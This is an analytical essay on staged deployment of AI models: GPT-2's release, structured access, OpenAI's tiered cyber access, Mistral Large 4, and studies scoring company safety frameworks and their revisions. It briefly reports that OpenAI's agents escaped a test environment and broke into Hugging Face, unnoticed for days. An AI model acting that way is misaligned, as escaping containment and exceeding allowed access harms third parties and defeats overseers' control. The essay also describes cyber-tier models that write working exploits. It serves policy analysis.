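# What predicts whether AI developers adopt staged deployment safety controls

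## What staged deployment is, and what counts as adopting it

Staged deployment is the practice of widening access to an AI model in steps, where each step depends on what the previous one showed about safety. A developer might start with its own staff, then add a few outside testers, then customers it has vetted, and finally the public. Or it might release the model to everyone on one day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the companies that publish their models for download have all faced this choice, and they have not all chosen the same way. Nobody seems to have published a study that estimates what predicts the choice, so an answer has to come from comparing cases. That requires deciding which cases count as staged deployment, which is less obvious than the definition suggests.

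"Staged release" is the older and narrower term, covering only the steps that concern users outside the company. OpenAI used it in 2019 to describe how it published its GPT-2 model.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore continue any text a user gives it. OpenAI trained four versions of it on eight million web pages. They had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. (OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for the first three.) The larger versions wrote more coherent text.

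OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 with *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019, but withheld the full model. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abuse. It also withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many groups would do so at first and to give the field time to debate what to publish. The announcement promised another discussion in six months but did not promise any further releases, so a reader in February could reasonably have taken it as a refusal to release the full model.

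In May, OpenAI published the 355-million version and defined staged release as the gradual release of a family of models. The pauses between releases were meant to give people time to study the models, discuss the consequences and judge the effects of each step. Since February, OpenAI had been assessing how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how much human help that took, what people were doing with the small model, how strong the demand was for good uses, and how soon somebody else would publish an equivalent. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million version, which favoured releasing it. OpenAI shared the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security research. It also published large samples of text from all four sizes so that outsiders could work on detecting machine-written text.

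By August some of that work had produced results, which were not especially reassuring. When OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, it reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Automatic detectors had accuracy rates in the low to mid-90s per cent, but OpenAI thought a usable one would need at least 99.9%. The company wrote that the credibility findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2.

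The last interval had the clearest purpose, which was to give partners time for research. Cornell was studying how easily generated text deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was examining the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing how well detection works after someone retrains the model on a specialized topic. OpenAI planned to release the full version in a few months but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

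In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model along with its findings. In a Cornell survey, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI treated the small gain over the 774-million version as a reason to go ahead. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though Middlebury had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too little to rely on alone. Other groups had published larger models since August, but OpenAI said it finished the staged release to give the field a complete test case.

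Evidence only partly governed OpenAI's decisions during those nine months. OpenAI gathered evidence at every step and said in advance what might stop the next one, which is more than developers did for many later releases. But it set no threshold, the unwelcome findings caused no visible delay, and by November there was little left to protect. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the February decision as an attempt to buy time for testing bias, preparing against misuse and letting society adapt. This is a weaker purpose than making release conditional, since the time passes whatever the tests show. The same work proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering report, whereas OpenAI made the release decisions itself in 2019.

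### From published weights to served models

At each step of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI published a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Anyone could download them, and OpenAI could not take them back. The company staged the release by model size because it could control little besides that.

Developers mostly kept the next generation of models on their own servers. Users reached them through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access*. Structured access means that people can use the model as a tool without getting the information they would need to copy or alter it. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either inside the software (the model refuses certain requests) or in the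 procedure around it (the developer vets applicants). Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls, for instance by retraining the model.

Shevlane argues for keeping the model on a server because partial disclosure does not work. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. A developer that keeps the model on a server avoids this problem and can also monitor how people use it, block those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, with approval required for both users and the applications they built. Shevlane notes that OpenAI acted partly out of fear of disinformation and partly for commercial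 reasons. Such mixed motives make these releases hard to classify.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders release options from fully closed to fully open, where the training data and code are also public. Between these, in order of increasing openness, are gradual or staged release, hosted access (through a web page), API access and downloadable weights. With more open options, outsiders can audit and study the system better, but the developer has less control over it. Unlike the other options, which are levels of access, staged release is a way of moving between levels. For example, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, which ended the hosted-only stage.

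Solaiman defines staged release as release in steps over a predetermined time, with pauses meant for research and monitoring. Under this definition, a developer can adopt staged release by following a fixed schedule. A stricter definition makes each step depend on the results of the previous one, so it excludes developers who keep to their schedule regardless of those results.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

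OpenAI's programme for computer security work is a good specimen of what staging has since become. The difficulty it addresses is that a request for a working attack on a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from the engineer who has to check that a repair holds. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, sets out three access levels:

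- GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, for general use.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, for defenders whom OpenAI has vetted. It refuses less when they search for vulnerabilities, analyse malware or check repairs.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. It is the most permissive and comes with stricter verification and account controls.

OpenAI illustrates the difference between access levels with a publicly known vulnerability. The default model refuses to write a working exploit and offers defensive help instead, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. It still refuses to run the attack against a live address, while GPT-5.5-Cyber does so. Safeguards at the Trusted Access level also block credential theft and attacks on third-party systems.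 From 1 June, individual users of the most permissive models also had to use phishing-resistant log-in methods.

When OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, the public got a weaker model than its partners did. GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less. The public had GPT-5.5 two weeks before the preview began, so anyone who checks only whether everyone got the model at once will miss the staging. Identifying staged deployment therefore requires looking at who can use the dangerous ability.

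OpenAI expected access to broaden as its identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse improved, but it did not say how good they would have to be. Access soon broadened. In August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the company admitted more partners to Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, in two tiers and gave the higher tier a new, more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* contrasts OpenAI's tiers with the tighter access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which about 40 organisations could use.

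### Stages inside the company

A developer's own staff and systems use a model before outsiders do, sometimes for months, and the developer can stage this internal deployment too. It might start with a small team running the model in an isolated environment, then give more employees access, and only later let the model act on the company's own code and servers with little supervision.

Published guidance gives little detail on steps before public release. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, treats "closed development" as a single type of release, with no steps within it. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers can use a model before any public release. Solaiman goes slightly further, recognising that a system may be closed even to most of the organisation that built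 it.

The omission matters because a model can cause harm without any user misusing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was involved. Soon afterwards, Engadget reports, OpenAI paused activities around an unreleased model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra was capable of novel attacks on well-defended targets. That pause is an example of staged internal deployment, and outsiders know of it only because OpenAI disclosed it. Most companies' internal stages leave no public trace, so any comparison between developers has to rely on the external ones.

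### Whether staging is needed at all

Some people who worry about misuse see little value in staging. They argue that a narrow first release would teach a developer nothing, and make legitimate users wait for no reason, if the developer had already found the model's dangerous abilities through testing, left a margin in case it had underestimated them, made its safeguards hard to trick, and monitored requests well enough to catch abuse. They also argue that most new models are only slightly better than the ones already available, so there is little reason to introduce them gradually.

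The usual reply is that the argument is valid but its premise is false, because no developer yet does all of those other things well, and a narrow release limits the damage from whatever the tests missed. That seems right on the present evidence. Engadget notes that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had got into Hugging Face, even though this happened inside its own testing operation, where monitoring ought to be easiest. The point about small jumps was stronger before any developer's tests had found warning signs of serious danger, and OpenAI's own statement about Astra makes it hard to maintain for the leading models. It still has force for a developer well behind the frontier.

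The objection also means that a company's failure to stage a release is not by itself evidence that it is indifferent to safety. The company may be careless, but it may also trust its tests, or its model may be too weak to pose much risk.

### A test of three conditions

A release is a staged deployment if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer limits access at first.
2. It does so for the sake of safety.
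3. It widens access on evidence about safety, so that a bad enough result would have delayed or stopped the next step.

Outsiders can check the first condition. The second is harder to check because it depends on motives, which companies describe favorably. The third is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. Indirect evidence for it includes a stopping condition the developer named in advance, results that appeared between two steps, or a step delayed after a bad test. GPT-2's release clearly meets the first two conditions but only weakly meets the third, because OpenAI named what might stop the release and then found nothing it judged serious enough. Trusted Access for Cyber meets the conditions to about the same degree. OpenAI said what had to improve before access could broaden, but it also decides whether that improvement has happened.

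Mistral Large 4 is harder to classify. Mistral, a French developer, opened the model to customers through its API on 6 October 2026. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that the company would monitor this preview and automatically block malicious requests. A second, private API would let leading security firms and state authorities test the model's cyber abilities in more depth before the public deployment. The weights were due on 27 October. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, they came out on the 29th, and Mistral conceded that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted its safeguards accordingly.

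On paper, this is close to a model case of staged deployment, with an interface released first, expert testers working alongside, and the weights released last. Whether it meets the second condition is doubtful. Mistral was still training the model in October, which explains the delay of the weights without any reference to safety, and it offered the preview at half price for two weeks, which would tend to widen access. On the public record, the case fails the third condition, because the company announced the release date before the testers had reported and kept to it within two days. The testers' findings may well have changed the safeguards, but nothing suggests that they could have changed the decision to release.

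With open weights, the decision to widen access matters most, because the developer can't monitor or block use once people run the model on their own machines, and they can retrain it to refuse less. Mistral presents this permanence as an advantage. One of its executives told Journal du Net that nobody would ever be able to cut off access. A developer that widens API access too early, by contrast, can narrow it again the next day. Mistral's only chance to act on what the testers found was before 29 October. So although Mistral released Large 4 in stages, with some safety work in the first, it is at most a partial case of staged deployment.

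A waiting list that exists because the developer has too few chips fails the second condition, even if it looks like caution from outside. You can usually tell why the list exists from the order of admission. A company short of computing power admits people by application date or by what they pay, and speeds up when new machines arrive, while a company worried about misuse asks who the applicants are and what they want to do. Often both motives are present, as they were with GPT-3. In those cases, if the developer would have opened the model to everyone had computing power been free, safety concerns made no difference to the restriction.

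A model that the developer withholds permanently fails the third condition, because access never widens. Solaiman lists Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as fully closed at the time. Withholding a model for safety reasons is stricter than staging its release, so it belongs in a separate category and not with releases that had no safeguards. This classification has to stay provisional, because GPT-2 looked like a withheld model for three months.

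### On paper and in practice

The test applies to single releases, but companies also make general promises. Many of these appear in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Such a policy typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. A company adopts staged deployment on paper when it publishes a commitment to it, or to making release depend on safeguards. It adopts staged deployment in practice when it limits, delays or tiers the release of a particular model on safety grounds. Adoption in practice is slightly broader than the three-condition test and includes withholding a model for safety reasons.

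A developer can stage a release without having a framework, or have a framework and never stage a release. OpenAI staged GPT-2 before it had any framework of this kind, and based the decision only on a sentence in its charter saying that safety concerns would reduce its publishing in future. Partnership on AI's baseline practices include setting up review processes that consider staged rollout and the possibility of not releasing a model. A company can meet that standard with a document and a committee, without ever delaying or restricting a release. Outside groups' scores for company frameworks have the same weakness when they are based only on the text.

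In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called a lasting gap of this sort decoupling. They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because the people they depend on expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A hospital, school or firm without the expected office or policy looks illegitimate and loses support. But the policy may get in the way of daily business, so the organisation displays it, carries on as before and avoids close inspection. This can happen even when the people who wrote the policy believe in it entirely.

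Decoupling seems to fit AI developers well, since governments, customers and employees all ask for safety policies while competitors release new models every few weeks. But one broken promise is too little evidence to apply the term, which means a pattern over several releases. Some apparent gaps between policy and practice also aren't real. If a framework requires restrictions only above a certain threshold, a company whose models have all stayed below it can release every one of them to everybody without breaking its policy. An outsider can tell whether such a policy is decoupled or just untested only after a model has crossed the threshold and the company has had to choose whether to apply the restrictions.

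## How far AI companies have adopted it: the comparative evidence

Measuring adoption in practice would require a list of every developer's model releases, showing who got access, when, and what evidence the company used to justify widening it. Nobody appears to have compiled one. Researchers have instead compared companies' published frameworks, their promises to governments, and their public disclosures about their models. These sources give fairly good evidence of what companies say they have adopted, but much weaker evidence of whether any company holds a model back.

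### What the frameworks contain

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a policy on severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recorded which of nine elements each of the twelve policies contains. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had not published a policy, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

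All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and all but Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA name conditions under which they would halt a deployment. But METR records only whether a policy contains an element, so commitments counted as the same element can differ widely. For example, METR counts both Amazon and xAI as having conditions for halting deployment. Amazon says it will not deploy a model above its threshold until it has adequate safeguards, while xAI's condition was that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

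Staged deployment is not among the nine elements, but several companies touch on it in the passages METR quotes. Microsoft comes closest to describing it. For models with novel or advanced capabilities, it lists "phased release, trusted users, and usage studies" and says it may share a model with defined groups first to learn how it performs in use before general availability. This nearly meets the definition of staged deployment, but Microsoft does it only "as appropriate" and names no finding that would stop the next step. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR read called for criteria on when vetted users may have a model with reduced safeguards, which amounts to an access tier. Google DeepMind mentions user verification as one safeguard it might use.

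Most of the other commitments are yes-or-no conditions. A company can meet them by testing a model, judging its safeguards adequate, and releasing it to everyone the same day.

### How firm the promises are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies on what they had committed to do. The group, from the research organisation SaferAI, based its 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Companies score between 0%, if they never mention the matter, and 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three headings and another did it for governance, and two more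 checked the results for consistency.

The scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic leads with 34%, OpenAI has 33%, and Cohere is last with 8%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting commitments that a competitor has already made in writing.

The results closest to staged deployment concern safeguards against misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get 40% for these, the highest score. OpenAI does best, at 75%, on describing what its safeguards must achieve. In April 2025 it wrote that they should resist attempts to trick the model, detect harmful use, and restrict some access to vetted users. It set out the three access levels for GPT-5.5 a year later, so here the written requirements seem to have preceded the practice.

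None of the twelve companies scores above 10% for setting measurable standards for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. None scores above 50% for a policy of stopping development when its controls fall short. Ten score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead, including who decides. The companies are therefore better at saying who will decide than at specifying what evidence would bind that person, which matters more for staged deployment.

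The ranking is based only on the text of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this can underrate a company with good habits and sparse documents, and overrate one that promises a lot but does not follow through. They also give credit for describing a process without judging whether it is any good. G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Six of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, Meta and xAI, have since replaced the version they graded, so those scores are already out of date.

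A high score does not necessarily mean that a company is cautious. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Smaller developers may have good ideas, but the researchers note that these companies may also find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

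### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies to measures such as testing before release, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, scored the signatories' public actions against a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

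The companies signed in three batches, and the early signers scored higher. The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all scored 60% or more and signed in the first batch, in July 2023. Apple signed a year later. The same six companies were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced models. They were mostly large or well funded, had been building leading models for years, and probably had more say over the wording than later signers did. Any of these factors, rather than early commitment, could explain their scores. The comparison also leaves out xAI, an important company to compare, because it never signed.

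Low scores on the rubric are also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments are often vague and that the White House set up no mechanism to monitor them, so a low score may mean that a company did little or that it didn't disclose what it did. The commitments also did not ask companies to release models in stages. OpenAI's score of 83% suggests that it tends to roughly keep its commitments to the White House, which is encouraging for its other promises but is not direct evidence about staged release.

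Stelling and colleagues recount a case from xAI that bears more directly on release. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with numerical capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. It published no model card (the customary report on a model's tests and limits), despite having committed to share evaluation results. The final framework appeared in August without those thresholds. This is the kind of sequence the theory predicts, but it falls short of the lasting gap that decoupling requires, because a draft may not bind anyone and this is only one release.

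### Grades for safety in general

The best-known ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers much more than frameworks. An independent panel of experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, says in its short summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), that it wants to create reputational pressure. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral in last place. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek.

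This ranking is stable at the top but not in the middle. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also held the first three places in the previous edition, of December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But over the next seven months Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Either the two companies changed a great deal in that time or small differences in evidence can move a company several places. The panel relies on public material and a survey, so companies that answer the survey provide evidence that the others do not. Only five of the eight companies answered it for the December edition. Cumming (2025), announcing the results for the institute, described their participation as a first for the five companies and a win for transparency.

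An overall grade also combines measures that can move in opposite directions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. This overlap is less surprising given that a company must make such a commitment before it can weaken it. Still, a company can receive a high grade while loosening the promises that matter for release.

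The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) summarizes its editions, the latest from December 2025, as showing that transparency improved at first and then declined. The index is at best a proxy for staged deployment, because a developer can publish everything about a model and still release it to everyone on the first day, or stage a release carefully and explain nothing. The decline also makes every other comparison harder, since they all depend on what companies disclose.

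### What companies change, and what they say about it

All these studies score companies at a single point in time, but frameworks change. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked whether readers could tell from a company's own explanation which of its commitments had changed.

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks. Seven companies had made nineteen revisions between them, and Zhu traced twelve of the revisions in detail, covering 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version, recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, and then looked for new commitments. A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope or threshold, who acts, how strongly it binds the company,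 what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.

The next step was to read the company's account of the revision, which might be a changelog, a blog post or a marked-up copy. A change is *announced* if a reader would learn from the account that the specific commitment had changed in that direction, *partially announced* if the account names the kind of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change, and *silent* otherwise.

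Companies gave an account of eight of the twelve traced revisions. These contain 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. That yields two rates:

- strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%
- lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%

The remaining four revisions are all xAI's. They made 88 material changes, and xAI published no account of any of them. Among the others, Microsoft had the highest strict rate, 86%, and Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision had the lowest, 48%. Only Anthropic publishes marked-up copies, which show every edit. It did so for five revisions but not for its largest, in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. It explained that decision at length, but by the strict measure a reader of the explanation would miss 58 of the 86 material changes.

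Several of the changes concern the conditions for releasing a model:

- Meta used to say it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Since April 2026 it says it will deploy such a model with mitigations. It announced this.
- Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024 it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" instead, and its changelog did not mention the difference.
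- OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its releases. In April 2025 this became a matter of discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions it.
- xAI had required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test before deployment. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a qualitative standard, without comment.

Of the 306 traced changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu counts 173 new commitments separately, and including them brings the share down to just under half of all material changes. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. The evidence shows companies adding new commitments while loosening old ones, and the loosening is what matters for judging whether a release condition will still hold next year.

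Zhu then compared how often companies failed to announce changes in each direction. On the strict reading, they left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations. The first is *structural secrecy*, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, which means that nobody in an organisation of specialists sees the whole of its work. The people who write a changelog would then record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. This accounts for a lot of silence, but not for why companies are more often silent about changes that look bad. The second explanation, decoupling, does account for the difference, because an organisation that displays a policy to satisfy outsiders has reason to advertise what it adds and keep quiet about what it loosens. Zhu does not claim that anyone hid anything on purpose, and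 suggests that changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about the new material.

The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, as companies were silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. The difference comes from changes that a company only partly announced, typically by naming a topic without saying whether the policy on it had become weaker or stronger. Zhu also reports that the gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, but OpenAI's revision contains only two strengthenings, and Anthropic's February 2026 revision contains four and has a gap of two percentage points. The result also differs from decoupling in the usual sense, because it compares a policy with the company's description of that policy, not with what the company does.

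No human other than Zhu coded the material independently. Claude models assisted with the first pass, repeated it three times and recoded the disputed cases, using Zhu's codebook. Claude is made by Anthropic, whose policies supply the largest share of the material changes, though Zhu reports that weakenings remain the majority whichever company is left out. Two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and in which direction they went. But agreement on whether a company had announced a change fell below the level that content analysts usually require even for tentative conclusions. Re-examining the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but barely changed the strict one. The finding that most changes are hard to identify from the company's account therefore looks fairly solid, but the exact share that companies never mention looks uncertain.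 There is also no comparison with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

### Whether the rankings agree

The table shows each company's scores beside its framework, with versions counted up to September 2026. The last column gives Zhu's strict rate for each traced revision that the company explained.

| Company | Framework: first and latest version | Versions | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Zhu: changes not fully announced |
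|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sept 2023, July 2026 | 9 | 34% | 1st (C+) | 56%, 67% |
| OpenAI | Dec 2023, Apr 2025 | 2 | 33% | 2nd (C) | 57% |
| G42 | Feb 2025 | 1 | 24% | not graded | no revision |
| Meta | Feb 2025, Apr 2026 | 2 | 21% | 4th | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, Apr 2026 | 4 | 20% | 3rd (C) | 75%, 48% |
| Microsoft | Feb 2025, Feb 2026 | 2 | 18% | not graded | 86% |
| Amazon | Feb 2025 | 1 | 18% | not graded | no revision |
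| xAI | Feb 2025 (draft), June 2026 | 5 | 16% | 7th (F) | no account |
| NVIDIA | Feb 2025 | 1 | 16% | not graded | no revision |
| Magic | July 2024 | 1 | 11% | not graded | no revision |
| Naver | June 2024, July 2026 | 2 | 10% | not graded | 71% |
| Cohere | Feb 2025 | 1 | 8% | not graded | no revision |
| Z.ai, Alibaba | none | – | not graded | 5th and 6th (order not given here) | – |
| DeepSeek | none | – | not graded | 8th (F) | – |
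| Mistral | none | – | not graded | 9th (F) | – |

Only five companies appear in both main rankings, which order them almost identically. Anthropic and OpenAI lead and xAI trails in both, and the only difference is that Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. They graded the companies' written policies, and explain that Meta makes more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring deployed models, while Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion. Other evaluators see a much larger gap between the two. AI Lab Watch, a website that also credits safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

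The agreement at the top and bottom is weaker evidence because the measures are not independent. The Future of Life Institute also grades frameworks, as one of its six domains, and publishing a lot raises a company's score in both rankings. Zhu's rates follow a different order, with Microsoft at 86% and OpenAI at 57%, but they measure how clearly a company explains its revisions, and a company with a weak framework could explain them perfectly.

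None of these scores measures whether companies actually delayed models, restricted them or released them in tiers. The closest measures are the parts of the framework studies that cover vetted users, safeguards and conditions for halting a deployment, but these assess only written commitments. The overall scores would be misleading as a proxy for staged deployment in some cases. Microsoft has the most explicit language on phased release but an average score. Mistral has no framework and the lowest grade, yet it partly staged its release of Large 4. If large, well-funded companies score higher, that may only mean that they employ more people to write policies.

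## Commercial incentives and competition between developers

Following a safety policy is harder than writing one, because it can mean holding a finished product off the market while competitors sell theirs. This is the usual explanation for why developers don't stage their releases more. A developer that waits loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while most of the harm from a model would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. So a developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will stage its releases less than society would want.

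Good evidence supports the first premise, at least in Anthropic's case. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the company had to file a prospectus describing its business and risks to investors. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, Reuters, 2026) reports that in a draft, Anthropic attributed customer usage, and therefore revenue, to new models and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The second premise is hard to doubt for large accidents. If someone uses a model to write a computer virus, for example, the developer won't compensate everyone whose machine it infects.

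But both premises apply to every developer. On their own, they explain why staging is rare but not why some companies do more of it than others. To explain that variation, companies would have to differ in what they lose by waiting or in how much of the harm they bear.

### Models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the best-known account of such a race in their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's precaution. Each team values a safe win of its own at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". At e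 = 1, a rival's safe win is worth no more to a team than a disaster.

Suppose all developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by L. If the leader takes precautions s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own precautions to just under s − L. Winning that way is worth about s − L to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. The runner-up therefore cuts its precautions to win whenever s·e is greater than L, so the leader can take precautions of at most L/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the chance rises to 75%.

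In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race to build AI, more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the risk of disaster. The risk also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and AI developers already know a good deal about their rivals because they all publish test scores for every new system. The winner in the model cuts precautions even though it would suffer the disaster along with everyone else, so self-preservation may not stop companies from racing recklessly. However, the model has a single race with one winner, while real developers release something every few weeks and none wins permanently.

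A more recent model deals with the release date itself. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, has two firms that each choose a date t on which to release a model. A firm earns

e^(−rt) · v(t) · (its market share)

where r is the rate at which it discounts later income and v(t) is the model's value to customers. That value rises with development time, but by less and less. The firm that releases first gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. If both plan to release on the same early day, either can go a day sooner and raise its share from a half to α while losing almost nothing in quality. The date keeps moving forward until going first is worth no more than coming second with a better model.

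In Qi's numerical example, where α is 0.7, competition brings the first release forward to 0.38 on the model's time scale. A monopolist would wait until 2.40, and the socially optimal time is 2.64. Rivalry accounts for almost nine tenths of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64, and the firm's indifference to harm that others suffer accounts for the rest. Qi chose the parameters for illustration, so these proportions aren't empirical estimates. Like the older model, the example still suggests that competition could matter more than who pays for accidents.

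Qi then lets firms release to part of the market first. A narrow release earns less and harms fewer people, and it reveals something about how dangerous the model is. Staging is most valuable when the harm is most uncertain. As the advantage of being first grows, firms use fewer stages and keep each one shorter. This prediction bears most directly on staged deployment, though Qi only sketches the proof. A shortage of chips could equally explain one of the examples, Anthropic's practice of starting with tight usage limits and raising them.

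Qi's model has two other weaknesses. It assumes that longer development makes an AI model less harmful, which fits a buggy product better than an AI model that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Qi also concludes that both firms release on the same date, and takes the four leading AI models that came out close together in November 2025 as striking confirmation. The paper's numerical example contradicts that conclusion. If both firms release at 0.38, each gets half the market for a crude AI model, worth about 0.15 in Qi's units. A firm that waits until 2.40 gets 30% of the market for a much better one, worth about 0.21, so one of the two would wait.

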